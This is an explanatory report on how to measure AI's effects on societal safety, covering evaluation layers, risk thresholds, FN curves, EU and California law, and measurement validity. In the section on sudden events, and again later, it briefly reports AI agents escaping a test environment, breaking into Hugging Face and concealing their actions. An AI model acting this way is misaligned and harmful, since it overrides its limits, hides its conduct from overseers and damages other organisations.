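# Measuring the Societal Safety of AI: Indicators, Evaluation Bodies and Accountability

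## What societal safety means and how AI can affect it

Societal safety is a society's ability to protect lives and health, meet basic needs and keep its critical functions running when it comes under stress. Hospitals, electricity, water supply, police and courts are typical critical functions. Artificial intelligence (AI) can put new stress on a society, for instance by making cyberattacks cheaper. It can also strengthen or weaken the society's ability to cope with stress as hospitals and public agencies come to rely on it.

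Most AI testing covers individual models and products. The developer, the company that builds a model, runs it through sets of tasks before release and publishes the scores. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in a product or service, may test that product again. Governments also need to know whether the development and use of AI, taken together, leave society safer or less safe. To measure that, they need to define what they are trying to protect. Norwegian officials and researchers developed a definition of societal safety about twenty years before today's AI systems existed.

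### The Nordic concept

"Societal safety" translates the Norwegian word *samfunnssikkerhet*. During the Cold War, Norway planned for emergencies as part of "total defence", in which civilian resources supported the armed forces. In the 1990s the military threat receded, while a series of peacetime disasters, including the *Scandinavian Star* ferry fire of 1990, showed how badly prepared the country was for other emergencies. Claudia Morsut (2020), in *The Emergence and Development of Samfunnssikkerhet in Norway*, traces the word from a master's programme in Stavanger, which took its first students in 1999, through a government commission on vulnerability to a 2002 white paper. The white paper defined it as a society's ability to maintain important functions and to safeguard its citizens' lives, health and basic needs "under various forms of stress", from limited natural events to threats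 against the nation's existence.

A definition that wide excludes very little, so in October 2004 researchers and officials met in Stavanger to decide which events belonged under it. Three researchers, Olsen, Kruke and Hovden, refined the results in a 2007 article, *Societal Safety: Concept, Borders and Dilemmas*, which brought the idea to English-speaking readers. By the seminar's test, as Morsut reports it, an event threatens societal safety if it meets at least one of three conditions:

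- it overwhelms the systems and routines of the community it strikes;
- it hits technological and social systems that depend heavily on one another;
- it undermines trust in the institutions that are supposed to protect people.

Ordinary crime, common diseases and isolated accidents fall outside, although the participants admitted to grey zones.

The Norwegian word covers both accidents and attacks, which English tends to split into "safety" and "security". The official 2020 definition, reproduced in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Societal safety in a new era*, names natural forces, technical or human error, and deliberate acts. This breadth suits AI well, since a model can give a patient wrong advice by mistake and a criminal can deliberately misuse the same model. Norwegian authorities have also listed 14 "critical functions" that the country must maintain at all times, according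 to *Vital societal functions* (Bruvoll, Endregard and Busmundrud, 2020).

Product safety, by contrast, concerns whether an item injures people who use it in foreseeable ways. Work on the safety of a single model has a similar focus. *AI safety*, a briefing for the UK Parliament (Rough, 2026), explains that technical approaches have typically aimed at systems that are reliable, secure and do as instructed. Suppose that most of a country's hospitals, banks and benefit offices build their work around one such model, and its provider goes offline for two days. Even if the model has no defect and has followed every instruction, the country has an emergency because so many functions depended on the same supplier. Conversely, a badly flawed model that hardly anyone uses may be a poor product without threatening society.

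### Why a capability score does not give the risk

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) describes two dimensions of risk: the likelihood of a hazard occurring and the severity of its impact. (How much risk a society should accept is a separate, political question.) Three further terms help explain likelihood and severity. A *hazard* is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can find flaws in software. *Exposure* is how many people or institutions the hazard reaches, how often and in what setting. *Vulnerability* means the conditions that make a person or society more likely to suffer from a given hazard. For example, a hospital running old, unpatched computers is more vulnerable to the flaw-finding model than one that updates its computers weekly.

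A capability test measures the hazard but not exposure or vulnerability, which can greatly change the harm. In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot gives harmful advice in one of every 1,000 conversations with people in crisis. Country A has 10,000 such conversations a month, so ten people receive harmful advice. Most of them have a doctor or a crisis line, and only 2% act on the advice, or one person every five months. Country B has a million such conversations a month, so 1,000 people receive harmful advice. Other help is scarce there, and 20% act on it, or 200 people a month. The harm is a thousand times greater in country B, although the model and its test score are the same. If the developer then halves the error rate while use in country B grows fivefold, the score improves, but the number of people there who act on harmful advice rises to 500 a month.

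Gandhi and colleagues conclude that capability tests before release, though central to developers' safety policies, have limited power to predict risk. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with comparable capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for their users. A score can also go out of date even if the model hasn't changed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a system assessed under restricted access may present other risks once someone connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users.

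Capability tests are still needed. If a model cannot do a dangerous thing under any conditions, the number of people using it hardly matters, and a tester can find this out before anyone is exposed. Capability scores also reflect the risk more closely when a single misuse could cause serious harm, as with help in making a biological weapon. Even there, Gandhi and colleagues include access to materials and the state of the health system among the conditions worth measuring.

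### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to build context into testing. Its starting point is safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to assess a whole system by examining how each component could fail and adding up the results. That works badly where people and software interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

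The framework by Weidinger and colleagues has three layers, each adding context. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, data and filters. The *human interaction* layer covers what happens when particular people use the system for their own purposes, including whether it works equally well for different groups. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on the institutions, economy and natural environment around the system. They use misinformation as an example. A capability test can show how often a system states falsehoods. Finding out whether anyone believes them takes research with people, because belief depends on who is reading and how the application labels its output. Whether public trust in the media suffers depends on factors such as the presence of fact-checkers and authoritative sources.

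The three layers are ordered from the narrowest context to the widest, and evaluators can work on all of them at once. The boundaries between them are loose. For example, if a system performs worse for one group of users, that may be an early sign that it will affect the group unequally across society.

### One harm, followed through the layers

A chatbot, for example, may give poor advice to a person in crisis. To measure this at the capability layer, testers write several hundred messages from imaginary people in distress, send them to the model and ask clinicians to grade the replies. They then calculate the share of replies that miss a sign of danger or recommend something harmful. The developer has the most complete results, including those for versions it never released, but outsiders with ordinary access can run much the same test on the public version.

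*Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), a review of research on AI agents for social good, warns that a mental-health agent may score well in a controlled evaluation but behave differently with vulnerable users over time. Real people, unlike test cases, hint, change the subject and come back night after night. At the human interaction layer, evaluators would want to know how often people in crisis turn to the chatbot, whether they follow its advice, and whether they put off seeking other help. The developer or deployer holds conversation logs that can answer the first question. The other two concern what people do after they stop chatting, so answering them takes surveys or studies that follow users for months. A university or health authority could run these if users agreed to take part.

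If a great many people rely on the chatbot, crisis lines might receive fewer calls, and emergency departments might see patients arrive later and in worse condition. The chatbot could also relieve pressure on an overstretched service. Hospitals, insurers and statistical offices hold the figures on calls, waiting times and severity on arrival that are needed to tell which is happening. But those figures will not show which patients had consulted a chatbot first unless someone adds a question to the intake form. The developer can see the chatbot's advice but not what happened to the patient afterwards.

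The Stavanger criteria exclude isolated accidents, such as one bad reply from a chatbot. The chatbot becomes a matter of societal safety when so many people depend on it that its failures strain the health service or damage trust in the service.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, divide the work similarly. They consider developers best placed to test capability, application developers and designated public authorities to study use, and wider public bodies to assess effects on society, with some responsibility shared at every layer.

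### Categories of impact, and what became of them

Evaluators can use the layers to decide where to look. For a list of what to look for, many researchers have turned to *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (2023), which Solaiman, Talat and colleagues based on workshops with experts in industry, academia, civil society and government. Seven categories apply to a system before anyone has chosen a use for it: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, privacy, financial cost, environmental impact, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. Five more apply to people and society: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

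Of the evaluations that the Google DeepMind team could find in 2023, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) later used Solaiman's seven system-level categories to score 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. On a scale from 0 (no evaluation reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand and contextualise it), the developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably comes from the sampling, since the team found the outside work by searching for evaluations in those categories. Sampling less easily explains why developers' reporting on bias fell over time, as did their reporting on environmental costs, which several companies had once published routinely. One interviewee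 at a for-profit developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

Reuel and colleagues left the five society-level categories out of scope because those effects depend on deployment. Other projects have made some progress towards measuring them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot combining model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and field testing with ordinary users. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, with scenarios such as meal planning. Field tests like these can measure exposure, meaning what content people encountered, how often an interaction helped or hurt, and whom it helped or hurt, but a pilot of that size cannot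 detect an effect on an institution. *CIRCLE* (2026) sets out a six-stage method for turning the concerns of people outside the technical team into signals that can be tracked after deployment. Gandhi and colleagues instead start with indicators of how well a country could withstand harm.

Research practice has changed less than the frameworks. Among the papers that *Whose Good, Whose Place?* reviewed, 30 relied on simulation and 12 on offline benchmarks, while 11 reported a user study and only five a field study. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) finds that organisations also have to justify using AI even though they have little evidence of what happens once it is in place.

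### Sudden events and slow harms

Rough recounts that in the summer of 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model got out of their test environment, broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal what they had done. Investigators of a cyberattack like this can establish when it began, which systems it reached and how long recovery took. They can usually also compare conditions the day before with those the day after.

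Lost entry-level jobs have no such date. One firm hires four trainees where it used to hire six, and another leaves a post unfilled. Each decision has several possible causes, including interest rates, and none looks like harm on its own. To detect an effect, an analyst needs hiring figures from before AI came into use and a way to estimate how many people employers would have hired without it. Weidinger and colleagues point out more generally that some effects are too small to detect in individual interactions and show up only across a whole system. By the time the hiring figures are clear, several years of graduates may have failed to find entry-level jobs.

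Whether slow harms count as societal safety is debatable. Høyland (2018) interviewed 18 people from Norwegian authorities and infrastructure providers for *A Contribution to Empirical Revitalization of the Samfunnssikkerhet Concept*, and one official at a county governor's office confined the term to "something that is sudden and goes beyond normal preparedness". There is a practical case for this narrower reading, since a Norwegian commission complained in 2006, according to Morsut, that the broad one was imprecise and difficult to use.

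Still, the definition is about an ability, and an ability can decline gradually. If hospitals stop training junior staff in tasks that AI has taken over, they become more vulnerable, but this may not be obvious until the system fails and nobody on duty knows how to do the work by hand. On this reading, a gradual harm belongs to societal safety when it weakens a critical function, leaves people unable to meet basic needs or erodes trust in protective institutions. A fall in trainee hiring would very likely qualify if it affected nurses or network engineers, but might not if it affected advertising agencies.

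### Which harms to measure first

People who agree on all of this still disagree about where to begin. Rough describes continuing disputes over what the risks of AI are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them, and says that some approaches have focused on catastrophic risks from future systems. Solaiman and colleagues instead considered only impacts that were already documented or that follow directly from current and emerging methods.

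One argument for putting catastrophic risks first is their severity. An engineered pandemic, or the loss of control over a very capable system, could kill so many people that no number of biased hiring decisions would do as much harm, and it might leave no chance to learn from the mistake. Even a small probability of such an event would therefore justify a large effort to prevent it. Another argument is that safeguards have to exist before the event, and measuring only documented harms would mean waiting for the first disaster.

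Those who would start with present harms reply that this argument depends entirely on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate. Identifiable people are already facing discrimination, losing their livelihoods and having their privacy breached, often with little say in how others use AI on them. Evaluators can count these harms and correct their methods by checking them against what occurred. The same critics argue that an agenda built around future systems draws money and official attention away from these people, based on forecasts that may never be tested.

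Much of the disagreement is about whether to trust estimates for unprecedented events, and how far the two kinds of work compete for the same staff and budgets. They overlap more than one would expect from the debate. A hospital that can keep working through an outage is better protected against both a criminal gang and a runaway AI agent, and a regulator with access to usage data can look for both discrimination and preparations for an attack. Some harms have also moved from "future" to "present". In 2023, an AI agent breaking out of a test to attack another company would have been considered speculative. Since the Hugging Face break-in, it is a documented harm and would pass Solaiman's test for inclusion. This weakens the case for putting off work on the early signs of larger catastrophes, though it does not show that such catastrophes are likely.

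## Setting the level of harm a society will accept

Suppose a health authority in country B, from the invented example above, confirms that 200 people a month act on a chatbot's harmful advice. The authority cannot tell whether the chatbot is safe enough until it chooses what to compare that figure with. It could use the harm that people in crisis came to before the chatbot existed, the number of people the chatbot has helped, or a limit that somebody set beforehand. Until then, the measurement will not settle a dispute between a developer who calls 200 reassuringly low and a critic who calls it a scandal.

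Industries that can kill many people at once usually set a limit on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models and systems at a given time, could have similar limits.

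### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A *risk threshold* is a level of likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity must change or stop. For example, a government might rule that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. A *capability threshold* depends only on what the model can do. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards before going any further once its model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A *compute threshold* is cruder, since it is based on the number of calculations used to train the model. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

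AI developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will hurt. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, but they could define those thresholds by capability. A capability threshold can correspond to almost any level of risk. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to pay little attention to how likely that was. A company might therefore tolerate more expected deaths from hacking than from biological misuse without noticing.

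Koessler and colleagues propose using both kinds of threshold. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model the routes from a capability to the harm, including how many people would want to misuse it and how well society could defend itself. From this they estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests its models against it. Because risk estimates for AI are still poor, under their proposal the estimates would inform decisions but not determine them.

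This procedure helps by making the company commit to a limit before it sees the results, when it has less reason to talk itself into accepting them. But a company that cannot change the limit may be tempted to understate the risk instead, and the uncertainty of the estimates gives it plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to split a scenario into stages and have different assessors estimate each stage.

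Later work suggests that practice has not caught up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still describes capability thresholds as the most common approach, and recommends making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework at 0% for quantitative risk tolerance. The developer indicated what it would not accept through the phrase "severe public safety risks" and its capability thresholds, but expressed neither as a quantity of risk, so evaluators would struggle to agree on how much risk is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often inconsistent with established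 risk management.

### How older industries draw the line

Established risk management begins by separating the danger to one person from the danger to a community. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as unacceptable for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

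Limits on individual risk can miss disasters. A chemical plant might expose each of its neighbours to a tiny risk and still have some chance of killing 500 of them in one accident. To capture this, engineers draw a frequency-number curve, or FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the plant's estimated curve should stay below it at every point.

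HSE proposes to regard an accident that kills 50 people or more as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. After Parliament discussed the study's reports, ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE based its general criterion on that decision about one site. It describes the criterion as a guideline for major industrial installations that may not suit other kinds of accident, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

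Setting a numerical criterion did not guarantee action. HSE later estimated that of Britain's major hazard sites, about 50 out of 1,400 exceeded it. Yet HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for the regulations that cover these sites, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction on the basis of societal risk alone. Under this policy, operators should make cheap improvements voluntarily but could leave larger ones until the plant reached the end of its useful life.

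The Dutch guideline uses one formula for accidents of every size. At a single installation, the yearly frequency of accidents killing n or more people should not exceed 0.001 divided by n squared. The limit for accidents killing ten or more people is therefore 0.00001 a year, or once in 100,000 years. For accidents killing 100 or more, it is 0.0000001 a year, or once in ten million years.

| Deaths in one accident | Limit on the Dutch line | Average deaths per year at the limit |
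|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | once in 1,000 years | 0.001 |
| 10 or more | once in 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 100 or more | once in 10 million years | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 or more | once in a billion years | 0.000001 |

(The last column assumes that each accident kills exactly the smallest number in its row.)

An accident with ten times as many deaths must therefore be 100 times rarer. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, calls such a line risk averse. If the formula divided by n instead of n squared, the accident would only have to be ten times rarer, and the average toll in the last column would be the same in every row.

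Suppose two plants each kill one person a year on average over the very long run. The Steady plant kills one person every year. The Rare plant has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and otherwise harms nobody. A planner who looked only at expected deaths would treat them alike. Both break the Dutch guideline, but Rare does so by a much wider margin. The guideline allows an accident that kills one person once in 1,000 years, so Steady's accidents happen 1,000 times too often. It allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a billion years, so Rare's accident is a million times too likely.

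The squared term gives 1,000 deaths at once more weight than 1,000 deaths on separate days. TU Delft explains this by the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths. The idea of societal safety offers a firmer reason, since a sceptic could dismiss that aversion as a quirk of psychology. A hospital can treat one badly burned patient, but 1,000 in a night would overwhelm it, and other patients would die as well. People might also stop trusting the authorities that let it happen. The extra weight roughly allows for damage that a count of the dead leaves out, but this reasoning doesn't show that the exponent should be exactly two.

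Regulators have set very different limits. At 50 deaths, the Dutch formula allows one accident in 2.5 million years, which makes it 500 times stricter than the British criterion. HSE's criterion marks the edge of what it will tolerate, while Dutch authorities use theirs as a reference and must justify a decision on either side of it. The Danish EPA's *Environmental Project No. 1269* (2009) found European practice converging on values like the Dutch ones. But Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Engineering alone can't explain this 100,000-fold gap, because the limits also reflect political choices about what an activity is worth and who bears the danger.

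A limit for one plant also does little to limit the total risk. In TU Delft's example, a car has a one-in-100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. If 1,000 people own the car, it kills an average of one person a century. If ten million own it, it kills 100 people a year, though each car is just as safe. Dutch researchers therefore proposed setting a national allowance and dividing it among sites. With their suggested values and 1,000 sites, the calculation gives exactly the 0.001 in the formula. Anyone adapting this method to AI would have to decide what corresponds to a site. A limit for each model would permit more total risk with every new release, and a limit for each company would allow a small laboratory as much risk as a provider with a billion users.

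### What the new laws define

European and Californian legislators have defined large-scale AI harm without drawing a line of this sort. The EU AI Act defines *systemic risk* as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on a model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

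This definition sets no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require a sudden event, so it can cover slow harms. Its main gap is that it covers only risks linked to the most advanced models. A benefit office's fraud-scoring software could wrongly cut off thousands of families, but it isn't a general-purpose model, and the Act deals with such software under separate rules for high-risk systems. It is less clear whether the definition covers dependence on a single supplier. If half a country's hospitals stop working because their AI provider is offline, the cause is the provider's market share, and a lawyer could argue that this has little to do with its model's capabilities.

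The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to set measurable criteria in advance for acceptable risk, based on model capabilities. They may release a model only if every systemic risk they have identified is acceptable. Each company chooses its own level, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both comply if each kept to its own criteria. Signatories must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They are also expected to look for other risks to health, safety and rights. Gradual harms, such as nurses losing skills, therefore get attention only if the developer identifies them as systemic risks of its own model.

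California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is more exact and much narrower. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct:

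- the model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's figure of 50 resembles HSE's, but HSE pairs the number of deaths with a frequency. SB 53 defines the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material", so two developers could agree that a harm has a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

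The list of conduct leaves out some sudden disasters. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, human beings are supervising the attack, and it may fall outside the definition however many patients die. The single-incident rule leaves out slow harm altogether. In country B, 2,400 people a year act on the chatbot's advice. Even if every one of them died, no single incident would involve more than 50 people, and bad advice to someone in crisis is not on the list. Nor would a collapse in trainee hiring count, since it destroys no property. (Both laws use separate definitions for the incidents that companies must report.)

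### Whether such limits can work for AI

No industry can derive a limit of once in ten million years from experience. Engineers calculate it by combining events they have observed more often, such as valves sticking or alarms failing. AI has little accident history, and many of its worst scenarios depend on attackers' decisions, for which nobody has a failure rate. Koessler and colleagues add that the relevant knowledge is split between developers, who know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society.

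Chemical plants are also harder to assess than the formulas suggest. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that risk estimates for rare industrial accidents varied by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. This made it hard for officials to decide on permits, so the Dutch government prescribed a single risk model with little room for interpretation. Analysts then got similar results, but the model ignored some of what they knew about particular sites. A government could do the same for AI to make companies' estimates comparable, but those estimates could still be inaccurate.

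FN curves are poorly suited to slow harms, because they need events with a date and a death toll. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) found a similar restriction in the AI company Anthropic's 2023 policy, which defined catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that a model causes directly. A company using this definition could miss damage that builds up across many models, each below the threshold, as well as indirect effects such as an arms race between states. Better forecasts would not fix this, because a gradual loss of capacity needs a limit in its own units, such as the largest share of hospitals that may depend on one AI provider.

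Analysts also have to choose a baseline. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so it makes sense to count only the increase that AI causes. But Koessler and colleagues point out that the baseline could be a world without AI or one that already contains competitors' models. With the second baseline, if ten companies each release a model that adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a major attack, every release looks minor, even though together they add ten points.

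Supporters of explicit thresholds accept most of this but reply that the alternative is a hidden estimate. A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, and outsiders can't criticise that level unless it is written down. British regulators faced a similar dispute over nuclear power. HSE recounts that many experts thought risk figures were too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand, and some thought publishing them would only stir up objections. HSE published its figures anyway because it believed the public should have an accurate account of important industrial risks.

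*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) puts this reply into practice. For each of nine types of cyberattack, it estimates the yearly damage using the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The baseline estimates assume little or no AI use. Experts then judged how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could complete progressively harder test tasks, and gave a range as well as a best guess. A computer drew thousands of combinations from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 raised the estimated damage.

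Nine human experts worked through one ransomware scenario. Because the method requires many judgements, the team also had an AI model simulate five experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold. Gaps like this arise easily when factors are multiplied. If one person's estimate is twice another's for each of four factors, their results will differ by a factor of 16.

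Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and a gap of that size would make them useless for judging whether a model falls just above or just below a limit. The exercise is better evidence that explicit estimates can reveal missing information and mistakes. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities of success, which suggests that information on criminal groups and their victims would help more than another test of the model. One expert, estimating how far AI would raise a factor, gave a value three times lower than the baseline without AI. If that expert had only called the risk "moderate", the error would probably have gone unnoticed.

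### Who should decide

Developers currently make most decisions about how much harm is acceptable, in their own safety policies and under the EU code. They know their models best, and someone has to decide before each release. But they also earn the revenue while other people bear much of the risk. Kasirzadeh warns that without a clear justification for a threshold, a company could argue for setting it at a higher death toll so that its own system falls into a lower risk class.

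Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, since regulators can demand evidence from companies and apply one standard to all of them. But expertise alone cannot settle how to weigh deaths against scientific advances, or present convenience against risks to future generations. Officials have no special authority on these questions, which is an argument for involving a legislature. On Canvey Island, specialists estimated the risk, Parliament discussed it, and ministers took responsibility for calling it tolerable. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI in Britain, where a House of Commons committee found that the government lacks defined harms and thresholds. A national decision would also have limits, because a model released in one country can cause harm in any other.

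The public can take part more directly, as California tried in 2026 through its Engaged California programme. The programme began with the recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires and later collected more than 2,500 ideas from over 1,450 state employees. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) describes two phases for the 2026 effort. First, any resident could answer an online questionnaire, open from 7 May to 2 July according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Smaller groups, meant to reflect the state's workforce, then held live discussions. Organisers chose their members by lottery from questionnaire respondents who had expressed interest, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*.

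More than 2,700 people, or about one Californian in 14,000, took part in the surveys and discussions, according to Engaged California's *What we heard*. Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the strongest support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how organisations can use AI safely. State officials used AI to help turn the comments into recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*, so the recommendations depend partly on how well the software summarised the comments.

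People chose whether to take part, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to volunteer. The lottery could not correct for this because it drew only from volunteers. But other evidence suggests that the concern extends beyond the participants. In a survey that the Carnegie Endowment (2025) published the year before, most Californians reported concern about a number of AI risks, including privacy, misinformation and cybersecurity.

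Wanting accountability does not set a limit on risk. The questionnaire covered how AI might affect jobs and the way people work, but not how much harm people would accept in return for what benefit. A group chosen by lottery could consider that question if organisers made it concrete enough. The organisers might describe the Steady and Rare plants, replace the chemicals with an AI system, and ask members which one they would shut down first and how much benefit each would have to provide before they would accept it.

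## Turning a societal harm into something that can be measured

A limit on harm is of little use unless someone can tell when an AI system has exceeded it. Deaths and the hours a hospital spends offline are fairly easy to count. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to measure, because nobody can see it directly and people disagree about what it is. Social scientists call something like this a *construct*, and to measure it they look for an *indicator*, an observable quantity that gives evidence about it, such as hours of use. A measurement has *validity* to the degree that it supports the conclusion people draw from it.

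Social scientists have measured abstract and disputed ideas such as democracy and media bias for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI face the same kind of problem and should borrow the same methods.

### From a concern to a measurement

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators who want to know how much of it a chatbot produces would go through roughly five steps:

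1. *Name the concern.* At this stage "demeaning" covers every social group and many different meanings.
2. *Define the construct.* The evaluators choose a meaning, such as text that dehumanises people or threatens their sense of dignity. They also choose the groups to cover, for instance women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.
3. *Choose indicators.* Research in linguistics and psychology suggests observable signs, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The evaluators count each sign and add up the counts.
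4. *Collect data.* They decide which of the chatbot's replies to sample, recruit people to label them, write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and run a pilot.
5. *Check validity.* They do this before anyone relies on the results.

Evaluators often have to go back a step, for example when a definition turns out to be too expensive to apply.

Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to finish defining the construct before they build the test. People who know nothing about software, including members of the groups concerned, can then debate the definition. AI researchers often go straight from a concern to a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used sets of test questions on stereotypes, started with broad definitions and relied on crowdworkers to apply them. The workers had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype, so it is unclear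 what the scores measure.

### Checking validity

*Content validity* is the extent to which a definition and its indicators cover the important parts of the construct. In the example above, a reviewer with a disability might point out that the list of signs leaves out a familiar one, calling disabled people "inspirational".

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a score reflects the construct it is meant to measure and not something else. A good measure should agree with other measures of the same thing and differ from measures of different things. Some tests of mathematical reasoning have low construct validity because, according to Wallach and colleagues, scores correlate with how often particular numbers appeared in the model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning.

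A measure has *predictive validity* if it predicts related events outside the test. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly. The company doesn't regard this as strong evidence that the models are dangerous, and it supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The quick tests would have predictive validity if higher-scoring models helped people more with real laboratory work.

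*Ecological validity* is the extent to which a test's results hold in ordinary use. A chatbot may refuse to give a diagnosis when a tester asks once, but give one to a user who has been chatting with it for an hour. A test made up of single messages would miss this.

Nobody has a rule for how much validity is enough. Wallach and colleagues recommend requiring more validity when the stakes are higher and checking it again whenever someone uses a measure in a new setting.

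### A worked example: emotional dependence

Suppose a health ministry worries that people are becoming emotionally dependent on chatbots. Dependence could mean fondness, habit or something close to addiction, so the ministry has to choose a definition. One workable definition is that a person needs a chatbot to manage their feelings, copes badly without one, and turns to other people less as a result. This excludes someone who enjoys a chat every evening but could easily stop, and someone who relies on a chatbot only for practical work.

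The ministry considers three indicators. It could take weekly hours of use from the provider's records, give users a questionnaire, or have researchers rate how distressed users are after losing access. The table shows invented results for three users.

| User | Hours per week | Questionnaire score (0–10) | Distress when access ends (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes software with the chatbot | 30 | 1 | 5 |
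| Ben messages it every night instead of phoning his sister | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Carla discusses her problems with it and has stopped seeing friends | 12 | 8 | 2 |

Only Ben and Carla fit the definition. But Ana has the most hours, Carla has the highest questionnaire score and Ben shows the most distress, so each indicator makes a different person look most dependent.

Hours of use are easy to collect for every customer, but they measure exposure better than dependence. They also rise if the developer makes replies longer, and one company's records leave out time spent on a rival's product.

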